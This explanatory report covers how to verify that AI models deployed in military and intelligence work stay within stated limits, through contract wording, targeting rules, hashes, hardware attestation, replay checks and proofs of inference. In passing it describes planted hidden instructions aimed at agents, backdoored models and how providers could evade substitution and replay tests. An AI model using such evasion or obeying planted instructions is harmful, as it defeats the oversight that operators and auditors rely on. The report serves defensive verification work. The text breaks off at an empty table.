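# Verifying that capable AI systems stay within stated limits in national-security use

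## What has to be verified, and for whom

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use general-purpose AI models for work ranging from writing memos to choosing targets. Much of that work happens on classified networks, which carry secret government information and are cut off from the public internet and usually from the company that built the model. The agencies accept limits on how they use the models. A contract may rule out domestic surveillance, or a technical setting may keep the model away from certain files. Verifying such a limit means establishing from evidence that it holds, rather than taking the word of whoever promised it.

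The models in question are foundation models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, explains that developers train these models on massive datasets so that they can perform general tasks, such as producing text, images or audio. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody writes the responses as rules. An inspector can read ordinary software line by line and work out what it will do, but no one can yet do that with a large model's weights, so most evidence about a model comes from watching it run.

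On its own, a model takes in text or images and produces text or images. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as searching a database or running a program, and the software carries out the request and feeds back the result. The model then produces its next request, and so on until the task ends. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already have altered a file or sent a message by the time a person sees it.

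More public information is available about military AI use in the United States than in any other country. The US Department of Defense ("the Department") has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September the Department began giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). For classified work, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among the uses of its Claude models (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

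The best-documented use in combat is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the software company Palantir builds for the Department. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the workflow. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone video. A user picks one, compares the available means of attack by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Language models work in a separate layer, where analysts can ask them questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir also supplies a tool there for building agents, which are assistants with their own data and tools. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the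 first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days.

The language models' contribution is much less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, reports that Stanley, in a sworn statement of June 2026, cited Maven's 2,000 targets in the first four days as a testament to what xAI's Grok had made possible. Both could be true of a platform that runs several models, but CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language features up to that spring, and an under secretary of the Department has said that it was "single-threaded" on one AI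 vendor. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which model did what, even though this is the most closely watched military use of AI so far.

### Bounds, audits and auditability

A bound is a stated limit on what people may use an AI system for, what it does, what it is able to do, what it can reach, or how anyone may change it. In an audit, someone other than the party making a claim examines whether the claim is true. Auditability is the degree to which a system and its surroundings produce evidence that an auditor can obtain and check. A system can stay within all its bounds and still have poor auditability because it keeps no logs.

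These definitions stay close to those of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "evaluation" for measuring or characterizing a system and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim about it is true. A score of 92 percent on a test is an evaluation result, and it can verify a claim only once someone has said what the score was supposed to show.

How much confidence is enough depends on what is at stake. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), takes the idea of "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, the more heavily someone depends on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence they need beforehand.

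### Five kinds of bound

A bound on use restricts what people do with the system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives an example from its contract, which forbids the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Most of the evidence about whether users comply with such a bound lies outside the model. For example, a request to list everyone who attended a meeting may be allowed or forbidden depending on who those people are and why the analyst wants to know.

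A bound on behaviour limits what the model does when it runs. For example, it might require an intelligence assistant to answer "no record" when someone asks about a military unit that its files do not mention. This is hard to achieve. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which then-leading models invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced them, but that failure rate is why someone would want the bound in writing.

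A bound on capability is stricter because it limits what the model can do, not just what it usually does. For example, the bound might be that the model cannot give a trained chemist useful help in making a nerve agent, however the chemist asks. Although a thousand refusals are good evidence about the model's behaviour, they are weak evidence that it lacks this capability, since someone who finds the right way to ask may still get the help.

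Bounds on access limit what the system can reach and where it can run. OpenAI's agreement allows its models to run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). Bounds on change limit who may alter the model. For example, *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its court dispute with the Department, says it can update Claude on the Department's systems only if the government and the cloud provider both approve.

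An auditor can easily check a bound on access and report that a bound on use has been met. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. That may be right, but if a weapon could take its directions over a data link from a model in a data centre, the model could be used in a fully autonomous weapon without breaking the cloud-only rule. An auditor who had confirmed only where the model was running would miss that use.

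### Who needs convincing

The operator is the body that uses the model, here the Department and contractors such as Palantir. It has the prompts, the outputs and any logs it chose to keep. It cannot see how the vendor, the company that supplies the model, trained it. But it can run tests. Axios reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Department has the opportunity to test models before deploying them.

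The vendor is in nearly the opposite position. It knows how the model was trained and how it performed in the vendor's own tests, but may be unable to observe it after deployment. Anthropic told the same court that it cannot see or shut down its models once they are deployed. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs its own safety software in the cloud and keeps staff with security clearances "in the loop". It says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", though its announcement does not specify which prompts and records those staff can read. What a vendor sees therefore depends on how the parties set up the deployment. A vendor's checking counts as an audit only when it tests someone else's claim, so OpenAI is auditing when it checks the Department's promise not to conduct surveillance, but not when it vouches for its own safety software.

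Legislators and official auditors can demand documents, and some hold clearances, but they can read only records that exist. The 2021 commission found that national-security agencies and their overseers both had trouble seeing into the agencies' AI systems, and that vendors were asking for clear requirements on what to build in for auditors. It reported this before models like Claude were running on classified networks.

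The public sees what the others publish and what comes out in lawsuits. A week into the Iran campaign, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude. Stanley's statement about Grok became public because the NAACP, a civil rights organization, was suing xAI over air pollution from gas turbines at a data centre. The Justice Department filed the statement to show that the data centre's power supply mattered to the military, according to the AFP report in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

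Rival states can observe the least about each other's AI systems and have the most reason to doubt what they are told. A government might sincerely want to assure an adversary that no AI model can order a nuclear launch. The most convincing evidence would be the design of its command system, but that is the information it would be least willing to share.

### What national security adds

Auditing a commercial AI company is already hard. Brundage and colleagues argue that it takes "deep, secure access to non-public information", and that today's third-party assessments mostly lack it. Their proposal covers only the companies that develop the most capable models, not organizations that merely deploy them, and they say that high-risk settings will need assessments of their own. In defence, every limit on use has to hold within the deploying organization.

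Secrecy also limits who can act as an auditor. Anyone who examines a classified system needs a clearance, and in these cases the government that grants the clearance is also being examined. The auditor may be able to publish little more than a conclusion, so the public has to trust the auditor instead of the operator. This helps little unless the auditor is independent.

The closed network also creates practical problems. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of the Department, said that the Department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and that secure computing power is one of its biggest shortages. An auditor who wanted to test a model on classified material would presumably have to compete for the same machines.

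An adversary may also try to make a system exceed its stated limits. A foreign intelligence service could tamper with a model before delivery, or plant documents with hidden instructions for an agent to read. The 2021 commission warned that the tools used to produce evidence, such as monitoring software and added sensors, can also give adversaries a way in for espionage and tampering. Making a system easier to audit can therefore make it less secure, and the operator bears that risk, often to produce evidence that someone else wanted.

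The failures that matter most may be rare per decision but grave in total. A fault that affected one target in a thousand would probably go unnoticed in most test programmes, yet it would occur about thirteen times in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. Whatever caused that strike, it shows how much harm can follow from a single entry on a target list.

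### The chain of evidence

Suppose a contract says that an AI assistant may place no target in the strike queue without an officer's approval. Before anyone can verify that limit, someone has to word it so that two honest people would agree on whether a given case breaks it. The wording has to settle, for example, whether one click on a list of fifty targets counts as approval or the officer must open each file.

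The auditor also has to know which model is running, because test results apply only to the version tested and versions change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. By September 2026 the Department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, an official told reporters (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, even a good audit of Claude inside Maven from January 2026 would have described a system that Maven no longer ran.

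Once the limit and the model are fixed, testers can measure how often the assistant tries to queue a target without approval, both in ordinary work and when someone is trying to trick it. Engineers can also enforce the limit from outside the model with a gate, which is ordinary software that every action must pass through and that rejects any entry without an officer's signature. Operating records show whether the gate was switched on in the field and whether officers were approving targets faster than anyone could read them. Finally, an independent person has to weigh this evidence and state how much confidence it supports and what they had to take on trust.

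A break anywhere in this chain weakens the conclusion, but some breaks weaken it more than others. A sound gate can make up for thin test results, since it blocks the forbidden entry whatever the model outputs. Nothing later in the chain makes up for a vague bound, because the tests, the gate and the logs may then each be checking a different rule. Without operating records, an auditor can say how the system should have behaved during a war but not how it did. Missing records matter most for bounds on use, because a gate can check for an officer's signature but not for what the officer intended.

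## Writing a limit so that it can be checked

Few policy sentences are worded precisely enough to check. To be checkable, a sentence must specify the system and version it covers, the event it forbids, the conditions under which it applies, the failure rate it allows, the confidence required that the true rate is lower, and the evidence that would show a breach.

The intelligence assistant discussed earlier should answer "no record" when an analyst asks about a military unit missing from its files. "The assistant must not invent units" is too vague to test well. A checkable limit could be that when an analyst asks build 12 of the assistant, in English, about a unit that the files do not mention, it describes the unit as real in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Testers must establish this with 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, results as good as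 theirs would occur by chance at most one time in twenty. A failure is any transcript that describes a unit absent from the file index. These numbers are only illustrative, and an intelligence officer might want stricter ones, but people can debate them before the tests begin.

Some limits can be checked without estimating a rate. If a rule says that the model's account may not open a certain folder, the permission list is enough to check it. Limits on what a model outputs need a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level, because output varies from one run to the next. Official definitions often omit these. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This allows for a requirement and conditions, but "without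 failure" means a tolerated failure rate of zero, which no finite number of tests can establish.

### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI published several clauses of its agreement with the Department on February 28, 2026, and added to them on March 2. The main clause lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes". The next sentence bars the Department from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

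The published clauses don't define "directed" or "independently," and engineers can't use logs to determine whether a model "directed" a weapon until someone defines the word. If directing means sending a command, they can record every message from the model to the weapon's software and look for commands. If it also includes choosing a target, a model that only chose a target for someone else to type in would have directed the weapon, but the message log would be empty. Similarly, a log can show that an officer pressed a key between the model's output and the launch, but whether the model still acted independently depends on how "independently" is defined.

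Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either. But the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Under that definition, a crewed bomber attacking coordinates that a model chose is not an autonomous weapon, so the clause does not cover it. The target lists that language models reportedly helped to produce in the Iran campaign would mostly fall outside the clause for the same reason. The Department could close part of this gap by treating the software "kill chain", which runs from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends.

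The words about human control matter most because they limit the clause to cases that another rule already covers. If no law or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the model may direct that weapon independently without the Department breaking its promise. The Department writes its own policy, and an auditor with perfect logs would still need to know what that policy required.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

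The directive's central sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) This design rule does not require a person to approve each attack, and the directive does not define "appropriate". When the Department released the 2023 version, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

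The directive requires three senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to do so again before anyone fields them. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

That waiver does not cover the separate duty to test. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through "rigorous" hardware and software verification and realistic trials, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Later changes to the system require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. An auditor could check much of this from dated records: whether the trials took place before fielding, covered the software version now in use, and were repeated after an update.

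The directive names the systems and describes the conditions, but leaves others to set the tolerated failure rate and the required confidence. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and it assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, but the directive's general duty to test does apply to weapons that contain AI.

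The directive's scope is a bigger problem for applying it to language models. It excludes cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, which probably leaves out a model that ranks targets for people to consider. It also does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, although the CIA has taken an active part in armed drone operations.

The 2023 directive may soon be revised. NSPM-11, dated June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public report of a new version. OpenAI says that a rewrite would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published wording supports this for the directive, which the contract cites with its 2023 date, but the phrase "Department policy" in the weapons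 clause has no date. That policy can change. In April 2026 the Department approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Unless an unpublished clause fixes the date for all the policies the contract refers to, an auditor in 2027 would not know which year's policy to hold the Department to.

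### The surveillance clauses

The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost any internal procedure is a constraint, so it is hard to imagine an analyst violating the literal wording. The firmer March addition says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and it records the Department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted the inclusion of purchased data among the most important changes.

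Whether "intentionally" or "deliberate" applies depends on what a person had in mind. If an analyst asks the model to list every phone seen near a foreign consulate in Houston, the log will record the request and the answer, which includes hundreds of Americans' phones. Auditors can't tell from the log whether the analyst was watching those Americans or looking for one foreign officer among them. An agency can require analysts to enter a purpose before each search so that auditors can compare it with the searches that follow. This would catch carelessness and some abuse, but an analyst determined to evade the rule could enter a false purpose and keep the searches consistent with it.

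Other words in the clause depend on legal definitions. "U.S. persons" is a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents, but a file of phone locations does not normally list anyone's immigration status. The clause also begins by making the limit depend on "applicable laws", so lawyers have to decide what qualifies as surveillance before an auditor can count instances of it.

Purchased data is much easier to check. Purchases leave invoices, and a permission list shows which datasets the model's account can open. An auditor could verify compliance with a rule barring the model from any purchased dataset that contains Americans' records. But that rule is broader than the promise, which forbids using such data for deliberate tracking but doesn't restrict access. The Department would have to give up lawful searches for foreigners in the same files, and it might reasonably refuse.

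OpenAI also reports that the Department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. A list of account holders would be mostly enough to check this, though it would not reveal whether an analyst elsewhere had passed results to the NSA. This promise is one of the most checkable in the announcement, yet OpenAI quotes no contract language for it.

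All of this assumes that the published sentences are the ones in force, which outsiders cannot confirm. The Intercept (2026) reported that in March 2026 neither side would release the contract. A lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Department's deals with four AI companies. One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. An outside auditor should begin by obtaining the signed contract, since even the government's lawyer could not say at once which text was final.

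### "Any lawful use"

OpenAI's main clause follows a wider policy. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo ordering the Department of War's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8 (Department of War, 2026). The memo also requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Department had not released its standard wording when a legal analysis of the memo appeared on LexBlog. Defense One (2026) took "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that already governs the use of force.

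Permission for "any lawful use" sets no limit except the law. A tester cannot measure how often a model breaks that limit, because a breach exists only once a lawyer or a court has found one, usually long afterwards.

The main argument for such terms is about authority. NSPM-11 describes a chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially alter a system that the forces depend on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that the military's rules cannot be left to a private company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes his remark from a CBS interview. Voters can remove a president who sets bad rules for the armed forces, but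 they cannot remove a company's chief executive.

Anthropic wanted to keep mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons off limits. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that both categories had considerable grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a vendor or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

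Those who want specific prohibitions reply that the law may lag behind what the technology makes possible. The surveillance statute named in OpenAI's contract dates from 1978, decades before anyone could buy the movements of millions of phones and have a model search them in plain English. OpenAI evidently saw some need to mention purchased data separately, since it returned within days to seek that language. Compliance with a lawfulness standard is also hard to observe, because the operator's own lawyers decide what was lawful and a vendor who cannot see the logs has nothing to compare their answer with. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance, but The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* notes that the memo neither defines the term nor explains how anyone would enforce the ban.

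The complaint about grey areas is a good objection to loosely worded prohibitions but a much weaker one to precise prohibitions. The argument from democratic authority is stronger, but it concerns who should write the limit and is no reason to write it vaguely. Congress or the secretary could adopt a specific, checkable rule without giving any company a veto.

The Department already asks for specific evidence when it examines vendors. On October 20, 2026, it sent its buyers contract templates for enforcing the administration's rules on "ideological neutrality" in AI. The templates list the documents vendors must supply to show compliance (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). By contrast, the January memo favors requiring less evidence about the Department's own conduct. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a monthly board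 that can waive any requirement not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is Department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive the directive's testing requirement too.

### One rule written out in full

"The model does not direct weapons" has most of the faults of OpenAI's clause. A checkable replacement is that the weapon-control software executes no command without a fresh human authorization tied to that command. In the six-part form, with illustrative numbers, it looks like this:

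| Part | The rule |
|---|---|
| System and version | A named build of the model with its settings and tools, connected to a named release of the weapon-control software |
| Forbidden event | The weapon-control software executes a command that has no valid authorization |
| Conditions | Every operating mode, including lost communications and deliberate attempts to trick the model; listed missile-defence systems follow a separate rule |
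| Tolerated rate | None in operation, where one case is a breach; in tests, fewer than one in 100,000 attempts to run an unauthorized command |
| Confidence required | 99 percent for the test figure |
| Evidence of a breach | An entry in the weapon's execution log with no matching entry in the authorization log |

A command is any message that selects or changes a target, or arms or releases the weapon. An authorization is valid if someone with authority over the weapon signed it after the command took its final form, it names the same weapon and target as the command, it is recent, and it has not been used before. If the officer signs at time *s* and the software executes the command at time *t*, "recent" means 0 ≤ *t* − *s* ≤ *T*, where *T* might be two minutes. When a target moves and its coordinates change, the old signature no longer matches and the officer has to sign again.

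The rule must also say how much one signature can cover. The Department of Defense directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but not a general class such as every tank of a given model. If each signature can cover only one target or one specific group, an officer with a list of fifty unrelated buildings has to sign fifty times.

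An auditor can check the rewritten rule by comparing two logs, without judging what the model was computing or what its user intended. A gate can also enforce it. The rule does not depend on what the directive requires in a given year, and it can stay in place when the Department replaces one vendor's model with another's, though someone must test the new connection. No company gains a veto, because the Department's own officers give every authorization.

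The rule also leaves out some of what the original sentence at least implied. It allows a model to find the targets, rank them and write the summary that the officer reads, which may settle the outcome before anyone signs. But it is stricter than current policy in forbidding weapons that choose their own targets after launch, which the directive allows after review. A drone that lost its radio link could not attack, so an enemy could stop it by jamming the link. Defences against incoming missiles need a separate rule because they may have only seconds to respond, and an auditor should watch for other weapons being brought under that rule.

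Officers can also satisfy a rule requiring human approval without reading what they sign. The thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign average one every 86 seconds. Several officers sharing the work would each have had longer, but the public does not know how many there were. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene.

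A commander can authorize an action carefully and still be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place, and Ramos authorized fire. The fire hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. A log of the incident would have shown a valid authorization from an attentive commander. Ramos still wants people to make these decisions, but thinks AI might have helped that day by flagging contradictions in the reports.

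An auditor can get some evidence about the quality of review. The software can record whether the officer opened the imagery and for how long, although a file can be open without anyone looking at it. A better method is to plant known false targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks, in exercises and count how many the officers approve. Testing the officers this way requires a second rule with its own tolerated rate and confidence.

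## Showing which model is running and what it did

A limit that specifies build 12 of an assistant is useful only if someone can tell build 12 from build 13. The two may display the same name and answer most questions the same way, so an auditor needs evidence of which weights a machine loaded, what software and instructions were used with them, and what the system did.

### Hashes and signed releases

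The usual way to identify a file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from the file's contents. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 32 bytes long even when the file holds several hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the file on a server in June has the same hash as the file an auditor tested in March, the weights are the same.

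A hash does not show where a file came from, so vendors also sign their releases. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the signing software hashes the content and then signs the hash with a private key that only the vendor should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to a company post cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). A valid signature shows that whoever held the key released exactly this file. It is no evidence that the model behaves well, because a vendor can also sign a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

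Operators often run a modified version of the model file that the vendor signed. They may quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips. The smaller file has a new hash, which the vendor's signature does not cover. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also produces a file that the signature does not cover. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning may alter only some of the weights, and it recommends re-measuring and re-signing those parts while keeping a verifiable link to the base model. It also criticizes current checks for covering only the model file and not the libraries and drivers that run it.

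A more basic difficulty is that someone has to compute the hash on the operator's machine. If the operator's own staff do it and email the result, the auditor has only their word that they hashed the file in use.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Protected hardware lets an auditor rely less on the operator's word. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current Nvidia systems run software in encrypted memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read. The protection also covers the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the computing and the links between them. At launch, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result. An auditor elsewhere can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before trusting the machine.

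*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the basis for trusting a GPU's signature. The chip derives its signing key from a secret that is physically part of it and from measurements of its firmware, the chip's built-in software, so altered firmware should yield a different key. The checking program follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, then compares the chip's measurements with a signed file of reference values.

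None of this identifies the model. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the report from an Nvidia Hopper GPU lets an auditor verify that the chip is genuine and in its confidential mode. Any model could be in its memory. The deployment in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses a start-up program to check the model. The attested software image contains the expected hashes of the weights and configuration files, and the program compares the downloaded files with them before it lets the model load. Attestation therefore covers the weights only indirectly. Someone has to read the start-up program to confirm that it makes the comparison, because if it doesn't, the attestation can be valid without showing anything about the model.

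The auditor now has to trust the chip maker instead of the operator. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through, for example, timing or power use. The Department may be comfortable with an American chip maker, but a rival state would not be.

Sources disagree about whether the hardware can resist physical attacks. *Attestable Audits* (2025) says memory encryption thwarts even these attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have moved toward very low overhead "even at the cost of giving up resistance to physical attacks". It says this is why the commercial products are collaborations between chip makers and cloud companies, which presumably guard the buildings. The second account is safer to plan on. In a classified facility, the operator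 or its contractor controls the room. If the operator is being audited, an attestation is only as reliable as the seals, cameras or outside custody that keep the operator's own staff away from the hardware.

An attestation also describes only one machine at the moment it started. It does not show whether someone exploited a flaw an hour later, or whether the operator showed the auditor an attested server while analysts used a different one. An auditor can address the second problem by requiring that users' connections go only to attested machines and by checking the network for others.

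The biggest omission is everything that reaches the model after it loads. Standing instructions, retrieved documents, tools and small add-on files of fine-tuned weights can change what a model does without changing the hash of its main weights. The attestation covers standing instructions if they are part of the measured image, but not if another program sends them with each request. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a commercial case in which Anthropic changed how its Fable model handled some queries about developing advanced language models. Anthropic made the change through the surrounding system, without showing users. After public protest, it switched to visibly passing queries that trip a filter to another model, Opus 4.8. Neither change would have altered the hash of Fable's weights.

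Attestation can still tie a test result to the model tested, which signatures cannot do. *Attestable Audits* proposes a protocol in which the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions into a fresh protected environment, and the vendor loads the encrypted model. The hardware signs a statement linking the result to both, and the parties publish the statement in a log. A user can later check that the model answering is the one that got that result. The vendor never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, which would suit a classified test of a proprietary model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the slowdown from encrypting the path between processor and GPU at under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights, and near zero for one with 70 billion.

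### Looking for a substitute in the answers

Without protected hardware, an auditor can check a model's output for signs that a different model has been substituted. The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) largely defeated this test by giving other companies' models a hidden instruction saying they were Llama, made by Meta. They also trained classifiers to identify models from their writing. Earlier work had distinguished unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy, but these classifiers scored between 48 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing, when distinguishing a model from its own quantized version.

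A statistical test comparing two large batches of answers did little better on smaller models. Its chance of detecting a real substitution stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, which is also its false alarm rate. Cai and colleagues got stronger results from log probabilities, the numerical scores behind each word, but several companies did not offer these to customers in 2025.

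A provider can also answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. Legitimate changes to settings shift the scores of a whole batch together, while a substitute produces individual answers that stay surprising at every setting. When a provider swapped 10 percent of answers, other tests set to tolerate the same legitimate changes had no power to detect the swaps after 200 requests.

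All such tests fail if the provider can recognize the test questions and answer them with the genuine model while using the cheap one for everything else. On a military network, the auditor's questions should therefore look like real work and come from ordinary users' accounts.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can do much better. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score ℓᵢ for each possible next token *i*. The software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, scaled by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

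*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

The noise comes from a random-number generator, so anyone who knows the generator's starting value, or seed, can reproduce it. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor recomputes the totals for a finished answer and measures how far each of the provider's tokens falls below the auditor's own top choice. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. The method detected a model quantized to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also takes little compute, since processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. An undeclared instruction should also show up, because the auditor's run would omit it and diverge from the recorded answer.

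Rounding accounts for the mismatches between honest runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU's order of addition depends on its type, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

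The auditor has to tolerate some of this noise, so a dishonest provider can make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted outputs from two types of Nvidia chip as legitimate, a slightly raised sampling temperature became hard to detect on one model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that no tolerance is necessary. Repeated runs with unmodified software gave identical bits when they used the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of the model across chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). A few routines for quantized models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive. Only the batch size varies from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step.

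Karvonen and colleagues expect real deployments to be too varied for exact matching, which is probably right for commercial services. But the machines and software on a classified network are known and change only with permission, so Cankaya's approach suits it much better. With either approach, the auditor needs the vendor's weights and the operator's classified prompts in the same place, and both the vendor and the operator may object.

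### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets an auditor check which model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and attaches a mathematical proof to the answer, showing that the committed weights produced it from a given prompt. To check the proof, the auditor needs the prompt and the answer, but not a GPU or trust in a chip maker.

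Until recently, proving what a model had computed took too long to be practical. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *zkComposer* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed two other systems, zkGPT and zkLLM, for comparison with their own. Then, in November 2026, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a prover for mid-sized open models, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed on a model with 400 billion weights.

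| System | Model | Cost of proving | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
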